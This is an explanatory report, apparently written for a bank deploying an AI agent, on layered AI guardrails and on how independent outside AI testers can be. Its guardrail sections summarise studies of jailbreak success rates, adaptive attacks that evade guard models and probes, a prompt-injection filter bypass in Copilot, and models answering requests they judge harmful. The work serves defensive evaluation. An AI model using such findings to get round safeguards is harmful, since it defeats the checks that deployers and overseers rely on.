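Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checkers missed the same dangerous actions. The test used 560 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. The checkers were the 174 fixed rules in the AgentTrust software and several language models acting as judges. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 59 actions. They missed 29 of the same actions, compared with about six if they had failed independently. The second judge caught 89% of all the actions but only 51% of those the first missed.

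The fixed rules missed more actions than either judge, 75 in all, but they were mostly different ones. Of the 59 that one of the Claude judges missed, the rules caught 52, or 88%, which is about what independence would predict. Yang also added a fourth layer to panels of three judges. The rules caught between 17 and 28 of the actions that a panel had missed, depending on which three judges were on it, while a fourth judge caught between none and 13. (These last figures count a referral to a human as a miss.)

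The bank's model and an AI-based guardrail are both language models, so they may overlap more like two judges than like a judge and a rule. Buying the guardrail from a different company may not help much, since Yang found no clear advantage in pairing judges from different companies.

However, answering requests is a different job from judging them. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that models often answered requests that they themselves labelled harmful when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large with more than half. Even a second copy of such a model, used only to judge requests, would stop some of the harmful ones that the first copy would answer. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

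Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the protection from guardrails directly by attacking two open models from 2023 with and without them. An automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced tried to get 100 harmful answers from each model. Against Vicuna, a model with weak safety training, it succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. A separate guard model that checked the inputs and outputs cut that rate to 3%, a reduction of about 96%. Five of the six other safeguards made no measurable difference, and the sixth reduced the success rate to 65%.

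Running all seven safeguards together brought it down to 2%, which is not a reliable improvement on 3%, and made the system refuse far more harmless requests. On harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, Vicuna alone refused 8%, adding the guard model raised this to 26%, and the full stack refused 83%. Ordinary customers' questions would be refused less often than these prompts, but the bank would still turn away many legitimate questions for no reliable gain in protection.

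The 96% doesn't carry over to other attackers or models. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. On Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, the first attacker succeeded only about 15% of the time without any safeguards, so even a perfect guardrail could have stopped only those attacks. A guardrail will therefore add less protection if the bank's model is already good at refusing.

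Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the failures of different layers overlap partly because some harmful answers are easier to get out of a model than others. This explained about 71% of the correlation between the failures of the six weaker safeguards on Vicuna, and about 34% on Llama 2. A deployer can't remove this part of the overlap by choosing guardrails that work differently.

### Dedicated guardrails and general models

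Most published comparisons test guardrails without connecting them to a model, so the results show which guardrails detect the most attacks but not how many of those attacks would have succeeded without a guardrail.

In 2025, the first comparison by Mariaccia and colleagues, called BELLS, tested five specialised products against six general models, which the team asked whether a request was harmful. All six general models got a better overall score than any of the products. GPT-4 detected about 87% of harmful requests, whether or not they were jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Two of the products caught almost none of the plainly harmful questions, because they reacted to messages that looked like known jailbreaks rather than to what a message asked for.

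The successor, BELLS-O, has more mixed results. Its first version covered 28 systems from 17 providers, and Waibl and colleagues have since added more. It now tests each product only on its main task, which is fairer to specialized products. For each task, the table lists a strong dedicated guardrail and a strong general model, with the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate.

| Task | Dedicated guardrail | General model as judge |
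|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard: 94.9%, 0.0% | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5%, 0.3% |
| Harmful replies | Qwen3Guard: 95.8%, 0.0% | GPT-5.2: 95.4%, 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard: 95.3%, 81.9% | GPT-5.2: 90.5%, 15.9% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard: 92.1%, 0.3% | None detected more than 69.2% |

Dedicated guardrails and general models detect ordinary harmful content equally well, so speed is the main reason to choose a dedicated guardrail for that task. General models do better on jailbreaks, where many dedicated guardrails also flag harmless requests worded like attacks. Dedicated guardrails do better on prompt injection, but Waibl and colleagues asked the general models to look for harm rather than injected instructions, which may have hurt their performance.

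The results for harmful replies come closest to measuring added protection, because the test uses harmful answers that a model gave. But Waibl and colleagues got those answers by directly questioning a model without safety training. The harmful replies that an attacker gets from a model with good safety training may be harder to recognise.

BELLS-O also shows that different guardrails can be weak against the same type of attack. For one of the 13 types of jailbreak, the median system detected under 12% of attacks, and 17 of 19 systems detected less than half. Combining several of those 17 would probably not have improved detection of that type much.

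*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) seems to contradict the first BELLS result. The benchmark has about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, drawn from seven public safety tests, and each system must decide whether to flag each item. Hu compared six general models with four dedicated guards on six of the seven tests.

| System | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Six general models, on average | 32.9% | 18.2% |
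| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |

Both results can be true, mainly because the studies tested very different general models. The BELLS studies included the leading commercial models of their time, while Hu's six were open models small enough for many companies to run themselves. One of the six, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 85% of harmless items across the full benchmark. Without it, the average in the table would fall from 33% to about 23%. Hu also ran two small OpenAI models for reference. They flagged 6% and 10% of harmless items, well within the range of the dedicated guards, and missed 25% and 19% of harmful ones.

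A guard's score also depends on the test items. For its tests of ordinary harmful content, BELLS-O uses only clear-cut cases, so a good system can have almost no false positives. *Safety-Flag* includes harmless questions designed to look harmful, as well as offensive remarks about social groups that contain no slurs. A guard can also score badly because a test includes types of harm the guard wasn't built to detect. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items in a benchmark that covers many more.

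These studies show that a bank can tell little about a guardrail's errors from the product's name, but not that one kind of guardrail is better. On these tests, a bank that chose ShieldGemma for its low false-positive rate would miss almost five times as many harmful items as it would with WildGuard.

### Public test prompts and new ones

WildGuard and Aegis, the two guardrails that missed least in Hu's comparison, had each been trained on data that overlapped with one of the tests. Public test prompts are easy to download and can end up in a guardrail's training data, on purpose or by accident. This is called contamination, and the guardrail then scores well partly because it has seen the prompts before.

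*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrail models for this effect, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All the models scored worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard, the best scorer on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, which moved it from one of the worst on the public prompts to second-best on the new ones.

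These scores mix detection with false alarms, which exaggerates some of the drops. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through would score much worse on the new set even if its detection rate stayed the same. This seems to have happened with Llama Guard 3 8B, whose score fell from 51.1% to 24.8% even though Young's figures imply that it caught roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detection. By the same calculation, it caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public set and about a third in the new one.

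Contamination is a likely cause, but Young couldn't prove it, and it's probably not the only one. Qwen3Guard later detected 94.9% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O, even though about 60% of them came from material that Waibl and colleagues had written or generated for the benchmark. It could not have scored nearly that high by recognising only prompts it had seen before. The new prompts in BELLS-O were openly harmful, while many of Young's sounded like ordinary business or research questions. Qwen3Guard may therefore be good at detecting new requests that are openly harmful but bad at detecting subtle ones.

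Young's new set is also small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Young also wrote it with an idea of which attacks would succeed. Some of the published examples could have come from an honest employee, so it's debatable whether a guardrail should block them.

The ten guardrails also tended to fail on the same prompts. In Young's test, 291 prompts got past at least seven of the ten. If each guardrail had missed harmful prompts at its measured rate but independently of the others, only about 140 would have done so. Part of the excess is presumably because some prompts are harder than others, as with the safeguards around Vicuna. Whatever the cause, a second guardrail would add less protection for the bank than its score suggests.

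A buyer can protect itself against contamination by writing its own test and never publishing it or sharing it with the vendor. A bank, for example, would learn more from a few hundred prompts based on its real messages than from another public leaderboard.

### Filters that the developer runs

A developer can build filters for its own model using information that an outside vendor lacks. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples that it generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, summarises the published results. In Anthropic's test of the first version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that would have worked. They also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and increased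 the computing required by 23.7%.

The newest version needs much less extra computing, about 1% by Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. That would be about 500 in a million, compared with the roughly 5,000 false alarms the bank would get at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports 1,700 hours of red teaming, and Anthropic says the new version is also harder to break than the old one.

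Other developers use similar methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, cites evidence that a probe backed by a larger classifier achieves most of the classifier's performance with little more computing power than the probe alone. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI checks for signs of misaligned behaviour every time its Astra model uses a tool, which takes significant computing power.

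A vendor that sees only the text going in and out can't copy the first stage, because it has no access to the model's internal activity. But such access doesn't guarantee good protection. One of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of those the attacker had adapted to evade it. Anthropic's second classifier may make up for this weakness, but the published results are Anthropic's own, and buyers can't test the classifiers separately from Claude.

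A guardrail the bank buys can add less if its model already comes with a good filter. The first version of Anthropic's filter let through 4.4% of the jailbreaks in the company's test, and a bought guardrail would be useful on the topics that filter covers only if it caught a good share of those. The guardrail could still add a lot on matters the developer's filter ignores, such as other customers' balances or promises about mortgage rates.

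### Limits on what the agent may do

The bank can also reduce the damage from a successful attack by limiting what its agent is allowed to do. Suppose 100 fraudulent emails a year get past the model and each obtains a £5,000 refund, for a total loss of £500,000. A guardrail that stops half of them would cut the loss to £250,000. If the bank instead stopped its agent from paying out more than £200 without staff approval, it would lose at most £20,000, even without a guardrail. With both measures, it would lose at most £10,000.

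The limit works even if the model and the guardrail miss exactly the same attacks, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. David C's rule on an agent's privileges has the same advantage.

Little published evidence shows how well such limits work in practice. Yang's test of fixed rules comes closest, and the rules and the judges missed almost entirely different actions. But the rules search proposed actions for dangerous patterns, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. A payment cap is harder to get around. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapted to the checks, and AgentTrust's developers had adjusted the rules using most of the test cases. The rules missed 52.9% of the 87 dangerous actions from a field they weren't written for, mainly cloud computing.

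Extending AgentTrust's rules to cover cloud computing made them miss fewer actions on their own. But Yang found that the extension caught nothing extra when the rules were combined with three judges, because at least one judge had already caught every additional action the rules blocked. The bank should therefore write its limits for the actions that would do the most damage if every other check failed, rather than those easiest to describe.

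Limits on what an agent can do make it less useful, and customers who are owed more than £200 have to wait for a person. Limits also don't stop the agent from saying harmful things. An agent that can't move any money can still advise a customer on hiding stolen funds or invent a refund policy, so a bank that worries about what its agent says still needs to filter its replies.

### The reply from guardrail makers

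External guardrails can be worth adding even if they don't fail independently of the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first one admits, and that correlation reduces this gain without eliminating it. Even the closely correlated pair of judges in Yang's test halved the number of dangerous actions that got through. Small classifiers are cheap to run, so a bank that faces losses of £5,000 per attack should probably add one.

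Guardrail makers can also point to their frequent updates. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM, which makes its own guardrail, compared 15 defences in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025). They argue that the simplest classifiers need so few resources that developers can retrain them continuously as new attacks appear.

Their results give this argument some support. A small classifier they trained caught 96% of the malicious prompts from the collections used in training and 91% of those from collections not used in training, a far smaller drop than Young found for Qwen3Guard. But malicious prompts were rare in the unfamiliar collections, so nearly half of the classifier's alarms there were false, even though it flagged only about 3% of the harmless prompts. An even simpler classifier caught 62% of the malicious prompts from familiar collections and 40% of those from unfamiliar ones,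 so it would depend heavily on those constant updates.

Frequent updates to a guardrail work best against attacks that spread, because its maker can learn from the first victim and protect the rest. They do little for the first victim, or for a bank facing a criminal who has designed an attack for its agent alone. Frequent updates are therefore a good reason to use a cheap guardrail, but not to give an agent more permissions.

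### Evidence from real use

None of these studies measures how many successful attacks a guardrail prevents in a working product. Waibl and colleagues say BELLS-O includes no real traffic and no agents. Anthropic's refusal rates come from real users but measure only how often its filters block harmless requests. No vendor or deployer seems to have published the share of real attacks that got past a model before a guardrail stopped them.

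Known incidents can't fill this gap. Aim Security's attack evaded Microsoft 365 Copilot's prompt injection filter, but a filter's failures are more likely to make the news than the attacks it blocks, and nobody knows how many of the blocked attacks would have worked.

A deployer could measure how much protection a guardrail adds by replaying the messages it blocked. Suppose a bank's guardrail blocks 1,000 messages in a month, and the bank replays them to a copy of its agent that has no access to real accounts. If the copy does what the attacker wanted in 40 cases, the guardrail stopped 40 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the other 960 blocks made no difference on that attempt. If fraud reports and a log search also show that 10 attacks got past both the guardrail and the agent, the guardrail stopped 40 of the 50 attacks that the agent alone would have let through, or 80%.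 The true share is probably lower, because the bank won't have found every attack that succeeded.

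## Can testers be independent of the companies they test?

Nearly all third-party testers of advanced AI models need something from the companies that make the models, such as money, access, time or permission to publish. Some testers also have friends at the company or a separate contract with it. A rule that removes one of these ties can leave the others in place. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

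### Payment

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, asks some developers to cover the cost of its tests. In its published principles, it promises never to accept funding that depends on the results, and to disclose in every public report whether it received funding. This rules out a bonus for a good result, but a tester may still want the company to hire it again. Suppose a tester earns $200,000 per test and expects four more tests from the same developer. A harsh report that ended the relationship would cost it $800,000 in fees, even though no fee depended on the results.

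METR avoids this problem by relying mainly on donations. It raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* described METR as open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers. METR has since tightened its rules and now says it can't accept donations from any employees of frontier AI companies.

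METR still gets a lot of free computing power from developers. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it said that this and its work with non-public models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR could use donations to pay for computing power, but it can't buy access to non-public models.

### Time and access

Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test it. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

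Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this was because the companies "have all the bargaining power". If a tester refuses a rushed job, the developer can release the model without the test. A developer may set a short deadline even if it has nothing to hide, because a two-week delay can be expensive when a rival is about to launch.

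Developers also influence what testers look for. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will each study part of its safety work. OpenAI promised them "deep access" to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the first phase covers a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR proposed, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

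Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A tester can be honest about the questions it was allowed to ask and still leave readers with too favourable a view of the company. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

### Permission to publish

METR did its earliest work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard this work as an audit.

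METR's position at Anthropic is now much stronger. Under the terms of October 2026, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what it removed.

Most testers don't have these rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and testers in the lowest tier need its approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio is in that tier for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with the company during the review.

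In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI said that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. But as recently as October 5, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies were worried that evaluators working in their offices might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major removals.

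OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a month. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI against false rumours, but it also lets the company block its employees' evidence when Apollo can't establish it independently.

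A company can also influence a report without removing a finding. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of Reuters' reporting. The researchers said the main conclusions hadn't changed, but readers who skim a report may learn more from its emphasis than from its conclusions.

### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

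METR discloses that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff. It disclosed in one report that some people directly involved in the project "have close personal relationships with AI company staff". Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff have worked at Anthropic.

Critics including David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That does not address friendships, which METR handles through disclosure and a conflict-of-interest policy.

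METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence against the critics, because they include serious criticisms that a tester trying to please the company would have had reason to leave out. But METR also agreed in May, October and November 2026 that the risk was low. It may have honestly believed this, or it may have criticised the details but softened its conclusion.

Testers may also hope to work for the company they are testing. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. The median American professor of economics, philosophy or political science earns $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. A job that a tester might apply for later is harder to disclose than a past one.

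### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the company with access like an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

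Accenture also makes money by getting businesses to use Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, its report could hurt sales for another part of Accenture. Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict at Enron.

NPR asked both companies about the arrangement. Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to the press releases, which didn't mention the potential conflict. In its announcement, Anthropic said Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would help it evaluate the models, and that Anthropic remains responsible for their safety. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this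 work", but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

Accenture's deal with Anthropic isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture also has an alliance with OpenAI to help sell OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Doing business with both rivals may make Accenture less likely to favour one, but it gives Accenture a stake in businesses continuing to buy AI from both.

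On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean for embedded evaluators. The letter says an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with leading AI companies, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic similarly says that outside evaluators of advanced models need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Of the three evaluators, METR comes closest to meeting these conditions, since Accenture has a financial stake in Anthropic's success and SecureBio needs approval to publish.

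### What testers disclose under AEF-1

Readers know about SecureBio's four days because of AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside tests. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes it. SecureBio helped write the standard and has adopted it, and NPR reports that several other evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted it too.

The standard includes a list of questions about the conditions of the test and about conflicts of interest. SecureBio's principles describe how it applies the standard:

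- **Access and time:** SecureBio discloses which versions of the model it had, for how long, and whether this was enough.
- **Conflicts of interest:** It discloses whether it received funding for the test, as well as any other relevant ties.
- **Control of the work:** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
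- **Methods and results:** It describes the tests, the tools and the scores in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
- **Removed material:** It says whether any removals affect the conclusions, and doesn't let developers hide poor results.

Readers can use these disclosures to discount a result. A bank that learns a tester had four days should treat a clean report as a check for obvious faults only. Without the disclosure, the bank might assume the tester had a month.

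However, AEF-1 applies to testers rather than developers, so it can't require OpenAI to give SecureBio another 16 days. Disclosing a conflict of interest also doesn't show whether it changed the result. If a tester discloses that the developer paid it $200,000 and that two of the tester's staff have friends at the company, the bank still can't tell how much to adjust the findings.

Adopting AEF-1 also doesn't guarantee a tester the same terms in every project. SecureBio says it controls the analysis and write-up when it publishes its own reports on models, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review. The two arrangements may not formally contradict each other, since the current review covers part of a company's risk report rather than testing a model. But readers who see SecureBio's name on both kinds of work could easily miss the difference.

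### Selling the test and the remedy

A security company that sells both tests and guardrails, as Lakera did, benefits from alarming test results before a customer buys its guardrail and from reassuring ones afterwards. The bank can avoid much of this conflict of interest by hiring one company to test its agent and another to protect it, because the tester would then have no guardrail to sell and no reason to make the existing one look good.

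Independence is harder to maintain when a model developer owns the testing tool. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo, whose software automatically attacks AI products and helps customers fix the weaknesses it finds. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build them into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, after the purchase was complete.

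If the bank built its agent on Frontier, OpenAI could supply the model, the platform, the security test and the test record the bank shows its regulator. Built-in tools would be convenient, and the bank would probably test more often. But OpenAI would be testing its own product, so the bank couldn't call the result a third-party test.

Promptfoo's customers also use it on products built with other companies' models, and Promptfoo says its users include teams at Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. OpenAI would therefore own a tool that can make its competitors' models look weak. Its engineers could make comparisons favour OpenAI without falsifying anything, by spending more time on attacks that work against Claude than on ones that work against GPT.

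OpenAI promised to keep Promptfoo open source under its current licence and to continue supporting existing customers. Open source code is a fairly good safeguard against hidden bias, because anyone can inspect it, and rivals can add attacks or make their own version. It is a weaker safeguard against neglect, because people inspecting the code may not notice which attacks are missing. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has biased the tool. A bank that wants to compare models can reduce the risk by also running a tool from a company that doesn't make models.

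OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new evaluators, for more than $5 billion, according to reporting by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests that it values its independence. Still, a tester that might sell itself to the company it tests has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

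A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that outside checks can be corrupted when companies choose and pay their own checkers. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

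They found that many reports under the existing system were false. For particulate matter, a common kind of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the existing system. The rest got a new one with these changes:

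1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
3. Other technicians revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements, which are known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

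Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. Those factories had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Because the researchers assigned factories to the two systems at random, the new system almost certainly caused the improvement. But they introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. For instance, central payment might have achieved little without the back-checks.

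### How far the trial carries over to AI

AI testers face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors when a developer chooses and pays them. But no public evidence suggests they falsify results on anything like that scale, and many depend on developers in ways the trial didn't address. A pollution auditor could measure a chimney's emissions with standard equipment, while an AI tester, even one assigned at random, would still need the developer to provide the model, the documents and enough time.

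The trial also relied on a measurement that someone else could check. If one technician measures twice the permitted level of dust and another measures half the permitted level, someone has probably made a mistake or lied. But researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model would deceive its users, so two competent teams can reach different verdicts.

Back-checks would still work for tests with a clear score. Suppose a second team reruns a random 20% of a tester's tests. If the tester has falsified *k* results, the chance that the second team reruns at least one of them is about

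1 − 0.8^*k*.

The second team's chance of catching at least one false result is 67% if there are five and 89% if there are ten. A tester who expected this check would have good reason to report scores honestly. But the second team would need access to the same version of the model, and it wouldn't catch a tester who reported every score correctly but described the results too favorably.

Too few companies train the most advanced models for a useful randomised trial. Deployers are a closer match for Gujarat's factories. Researchers could recruit 400 companies with customer-service agents, let a random half choose and pay their own testers, and assign the rest testers paid from a central fund. A separate team could then attack a sample of agents from both groups and see which group's testers had missed or played down more faults. This would directly test the effect of payment and choice, at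 least for ordinary products such as the bank's agent.

### Comparing the remedies

Several proposals would weaken the ties between testers and companies, but none of them would remove every kind of dependence.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees: companies pay into a common fund | A tester wouldn't lose a direct payment by criticising one company | The company might still choose the tester and limit its access |
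| Assignment by a regulator | A company couldn't look for a lenient tester, and a tester wouldn't need to win its next job from the company | The company would still control the model and the documents |
| Accreditation | Unqualified testers, and those with obvious conflicts, could lose the right to test | A qualified tester could still depend on a client |
| A body that audits auditors | Testers would risk discovery if they did careless or dishonest work | The body would need access to the same secrets, and staff with the same rare skills |
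| Cooling-off periods between testing a company and working for it | Testers would have less reason to please a future employer | Friendships would remain, and fewer experts might agree to become testers |

Pooling fees seems the easiest option to start with, and Anthropic supports it in principle. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund paid for by leading developers, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. But the Forum is the developers' association, so if it also decided which testers got the money, a tester would have to please the whole industry instead of one company. The fund therefore needs trustees whom the developers can't appoint or dismiss.

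The IVO model goes further by combining an independent fund with the assignment of testers, much as in Gujarat. That would deal with the $800,000 problem, since a tester wouldn't lose future work by writing a harsh report on one developer. To deal with SecureBio's problem as well, the rules would have to set a minimum testing period and stop the developer from releasing the model until that period ended.

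Accreditation suits a field where buyers can't easily judge quality. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes work to check AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discusses making it a profession. A licence could require testers to disclose conflicts of interest and keep records, and an oversight body could check that they did. But a licence would guarantee little until the profession agreed on which tests work.

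Under an American cooling-off rule in place since 2002, an accounting firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top executives helped audit it for the firm within the previous year. A similar rule for AI might stop people from leading a test of a developer and joining that developer the following month.

To protect trade secrets, the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. This could make testers less independent, because a small tester would depend on a single client if the ban covered the whole organisation. Applying the ban only to individuals would protect the same secrets and let the organisation keep several clients.

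### Too few people without ties

The main objection to strict independence rules is that they would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and "that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed". Andrew Freedman of Fathom estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. An inexperienced tester with no industry ties might miss more than a skilled tester who has a friend at the company.

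Banning testers with any tie to the industry would exclude many qualified people, but narrower rules would exclude far fewer. Suppose 60 people can lead a difficult test, and 45 of them have close ties to one of three developers, 15 to each. A full ban would leave only 15 people to test all three developers. If people were barred only from testing the developer they have ties to, each test would exclude 15 people and leave 45. Thirty of those 45 would have ties to a rival and might be too harsh, so it would help to mix people with different backgrounds on each team.

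A shortage of experts doesn't justify every tie between testers and developers. Someone may have learned to test models at OpenAI, but the firm that now employs them can still refuse a sales partnership with OpenAI. Developers can also give testers more days for testing, and a common fund can pay them, without making the testers any less skilled.

Anka Reuel of Stanford points out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. They could do some of the work that doesn't need inside knowledge, such as testing whether the bank's agent treats customers fairly. A university researcher could do that without asking any developer for access, if the bank agreed.

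## What laws and public pledges require

A law could give testers the access and time they can't get through negotiation. But as of December 2026, no American law required outside testing of advanced AI models for flaws. Illinois comes closest, with mandatory audits from 2028, though these mainly check whether a developer keeps its own safety promises. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside tests of models, but signing it is voluntary.

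| Rule or pledge | Whom it covers | From | What an outsider has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | January 2027 | Nothing |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Much the same developers | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Audit the company's compliance every year |
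| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2025 | Nothing, because the developer may evaluate the model itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | July 2025 | Test the model, with two exceptions |
| Agreements with CAISI, the US government's testing centre | Five developers | 2024 for the first two | Test models before and after release |
| White House accord | Six companies | September 2026 | Assess whether the company's controls work |

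### Illinois's audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, including any later retraining. A company that trains a frontier model must undergo an annual audit if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has less revenue would have lighter duties and wouldn't need the audit. The bank has no duties under the Act because it doesn't train frontier models.

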